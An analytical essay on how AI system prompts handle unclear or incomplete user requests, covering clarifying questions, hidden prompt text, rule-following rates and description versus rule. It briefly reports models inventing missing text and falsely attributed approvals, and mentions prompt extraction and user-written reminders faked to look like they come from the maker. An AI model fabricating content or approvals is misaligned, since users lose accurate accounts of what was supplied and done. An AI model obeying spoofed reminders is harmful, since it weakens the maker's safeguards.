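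OpenAI puts more weight on w in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. To illustrate the risks of a model misunderstanding its task, OpenAI (2025) describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. As a precaution, it recommends working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". This would cover the ibuprofen question too, since the right dose depends heavily on who will take it.

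But "as appropriate" leaves the model to judge what is appropriate, which is the difficult part. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the general instruction to state assumptions and ask questions among the spec's guidelines, which are defaults that developers and users can change. Stating the assumption is a useful compromise because it makes a wrong guess easier to correct. If the model writes "I've assumed you want the files sorted into folders" before touching the files, the user can object.

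### Developers who want questions first

Some programmers immediately disliked Anthropic's April section. One already required the model to interview them before starting any work, because they had found that what they wanted otherwise got lost in the conversation. The model had to save the answers in a file, attach the file to its plan, and follow the answers wherever they conflicted with the plan.

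Laban and colleagues' experiments support this way of working, because GPT-4o did much better when it received all the pieces of a request in one list. An interview file is such a list, and it also keeps the user's answers separate from the model's guesses.

The two sides are mostly describing different jobs. A chat model can write a speech in seconds, so a bad guess wastes little time. A coding agent may work for an hour on a wrong assumption and change a dozen files, so a few questions at the start seem worth the time. Some programmers complained that Opus 5 was too ready to start work without clarifying things, though such complaints don't show how often it happened.

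Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has its own instruction against asking the user questions, which Milco objected to in the post *Proceed Without Asking*. Milco found it telling the model that "The user is not watching in real time" and couldn't answer questions during a task. Claude was to go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the original request, and stop for destructive ones. The instruction appeared only under certain settings, which Anthropic hadn't specified. Milco suspected that business accounts might not receive it, or that Anthropic was testing it on some users.

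The rule is reasonable for an agent left running overnight, when a question asked at midnight would hold up the work until morning. But Claude Code also gave the model this rule when working with a user who wanted to be consulted, so the model was wrongly told that nobody was there. As a temporary fix, Milco added a section called "Collaborative Operation" to a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. The model then receives both the claim that nobody is there and instructions for working with the user.

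Anthropic offers developers a choice between having Claude act by default and having it wait for explicit instructions. *Official Claude Prompting*, a newsletter article that quotes the company's prompting guide, includes a sample system prompt for each. Under the first, if the user's intent is unclear, Claude is to infer the most useful likely action and proceed, using tools to find missing details "instead of guessing".

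The first prompt lets Claude guess what the user wants done, but tells it to look up the facts it needs to do it. Looking things up works well for facts such as a file name or the date of a meeting, but badly when the fact doesn't exist. In July 2025, as Willison recorded, people asked xAI's Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", a name from a viral meme. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for it, and later added the words "even when asked".

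OpenAI has also used a system prompt to make a model ask questions before it answers. Study mode, a ChatGPT feature for students launched in July 2025, depends on custom instructions. Willison extracted them by asking ChatGPT for the text, and several attempts gave the same result. The instructions tell the model to ask for a student's goals or school year "before diving in" if it doesn't know them, and to keep the questions light. If the student doesn't answer, it should aim its explanations at a 10th-grade student, aged about 15 or 16.

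That fallback is a good idea for other products too. A rule that only tells a model to ask doesn't cover what to do if the user ignores the question, so the model may ask again or make a guess that neither the developer nor the user chose. OpenAI chose the guess in advance and let the user replace it.

### What Anthropic doesn't publish

The published text is only the core of what Claude receives in the app. In September 2026 Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations and got detailed rules that were not in the published prompt. Claude said the app adds instructions for whichever features are switched on, including memory, search and file creation. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one is consistent with the difference in length between the published Opus 5 prompt,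 which is a few thousand words long, and the leaked one described by 0dev, which had about 25,000.

Some of the unpublished text may deal with unclear messages. When Willison asked for Claude's list of tools in April, the list included one called `ask_user_input_v0`. The name suggests that it lets Claude ask the user questions, and its description could easily include advice on when to do so. Anthropic's archive leaves out tool descriptions, so readers of the published text alone may underestimate how much Claude is encouraged to ask.

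The same gap limits what we can learn from the archive about why the fault with "see the below" faded on Opus 5 in early August. The prompts from July 24, before the fault became known, and November 9 contain the same sentence about missing files, and neither mentions pasted text that fails to arrive. If Anthropic fixed the fault with an instruction, it must have put that instruction in an unpublished block or removed it by November. A change to the model or its settings seems at least as likely.

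Developers who use an API can't always see everything the model receives either. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without supplying a system prompt, and it answered correctly. When Willison added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was evidently adding text of its own that included the date, so a test "without a system prompt" on such a model may still include instructions from its maker.

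### How well do the instructions work?

Opus 5's system prompt already had the line about missing files when people discovered that the model would write the missing text after "see the below". The line was about files, and these users had promised text in the message itself, so the model wasn't clearly disobeying it. The trick failed for one LessWrong user when the wording suggested a file. If those attempts were in the app, Anthropic's line may be the reason. That would mean Claude obeyed the line when a file seemed to be missing, but the line didn't stop it from making up text missing from the message.

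Someone could test this by sending Opus 5 "see the file below" and "see the text below" through the API, with and without Anthropic's sentence. If the sentence matters, it should reduce invented files much more than invented text.

Anthropic has had more trouble stopping Claude from using the word "genuinely". In February 2026 the company told Claude to avoid it, along with "honestly" and "straightforward". It dropped the rule in April for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer tended to use these words. Anthropic added a similar rule in May for Opus 4.8 and restored the original three words in July for Opus 5. Yet Nicholls noticed "genuinely" again and again in Opus 5's replies to "see the below" in the app.

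The model may have disobeyed, but the wording of its instructions could also explain those replies. Anthropic writes nearly all its instructions as statements about Claude, such as "Claude avoids saying" a word or "Claude checks for itself". In those replies, the model was writing what a user might have pasted. A rule about how Claude talks, or what Claude does when a file is missing, may have little effect on text that the model is writing as somebody else.

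A worked example in a system prompt can strongly affect a model's reply. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent Claude the parent's message and got the axolotl, in almost the same words. This was one attempt using the exact message from the prompt, so it shows very little about how Claude would treat a different character. But it suggests that developers could try adding an example of a half-typed question followed by a short clarifying question, which would give the model a pattern to continue as well as a rule to apply. They would need to test it on messages unlike the example and check that the model didn't start questioning complete requests.

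The safety instructions that improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in Anthropic's tests were easier to follow than an instruction to ask before answering. Post-training already teaches Claude to refuse harmful requests, whereas asking first often goes against a model's default behavior.

Models also differ greatly in how closely they follow system prompts, as the RaguTeam competition entry and Nama and colleagues' group chats showed. A developer who copies a maker's wording into a prompt for a different model can't assume it will work equally well.

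### More rules and longer conversations

Even a model that follows each rule well can easily break one of many. If it follows each of n rules with probability r, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all of them with probability

rⁿ

If a model follows each instruction with probability r = 0.99 and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all n = 50 instructions only about 61% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, and few messages involve fifty instructions, so this isn't an estimate for Claude. But a rate that is excellent for one instruction may still be too low for a long prompt.

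Rules can also conflict. When asked about medicine for a child, Claude is supposed to ask for the child's age and weight, but it is also supposed to avoid asking more than one question and to address an ambiguous query before asking anything. The prompt doesn't rank these instructions. A person would see at once that the medicine rule takes priority and that "How old is she, and what does she weigh?" is close enough to one question, and Claude probably would too. But each new exception creates more combinations that nobody has tried.

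In September 2025, Anthropic wrote in the prompt itself that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations". To counter this, the software adds a reminder to the end of the user's message, which puts the instruction close to where the model starts writing instead of thousands of words earlier. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature. Users can set a goal, and the software injects instructions at the end of each turn until the agent judges the goal met or uses up its token budget.

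A reminder in the user's message can be faked, because users can write one too. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in the user's turn that pushes against Claude's values, even if the text claims to come from Anthropic. A reminder also puts more text the user didn't write in the user's turn, and the invented approvals in Claude Code showed that models sometimes attribute text to the wrong writer.

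### Why a description may work where a rule fails

The messaging prompt that stopped Opus 5's stories after three hyphens in all 24 calls described the situation and didn't forbid anything.

The difference between a description and a rule is easier to see if we split the chance that a model invents the missing text into two parts:

P(invents) = P(document) × P(invents | document) + P(chat) × P(invents | chat)

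Here P(document) is the probability that the model treats the message as the start of a document, and P(chat) is the probability that it treats the message as part of a conversation. Suppose the model always invents text in the first case and never in the second. If a description lowers P(document) from 75 to 5 per cent, the share of replies with invented text also falls from 75 to 5 per cent, even though the model still behaves the same way in each case.

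Suppose a user asks for a summary of three articles but supplies only two, and the model invents the third in 80 per cent of such conversations. The model already treats the exchange as a conversation, so P(document) is close to zero, and telling it that it is chatting with a user changes almost nothing. The system prompt instead has to make the model invent articles less often, which means counteracting a habit from training.

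This fits Laban and colleagues' finding that their warning hardly improved GPT-4o's scores on requests given in pieces. The warning described the situation correctly, but GPT-4o already had the information that it was in a conversation. The problem was its habit of answering early. Rules have to overcome such habits, and they can do so to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues' instruction to ask when a question was underspecified made models abstain more often.

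Bans on particular words or topics may also be weakened by having to name what they forbid, because a model predicts text from the words before it. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex told it never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison wondered whether the axolotl in Anthropic's example would make Fable 5.1 slightly more likely to think of axolotls. No one has shown that either effect matters in practice, and the instruction not to mention a word presumably outweighs the mention in most cases.

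No published experiment seems to compare a description with a rule on the same unfinished messages. The blogger's two prompts for Opus 5 were both descriptions, one much vaguer than the other. A proper test would need four system prompts: none, a description of the chat, a rule to ask about anything essential that is missing, and both together. Running each prompt 300 times on each of three messages (the hyphens, the half-typed ibuprofen question and the missing report) would take 3,600 calls. The description should help most with the hyphens, and the rule with the missing report. If the rule stopped the stories as well as the description, the explanation above would be wrong.
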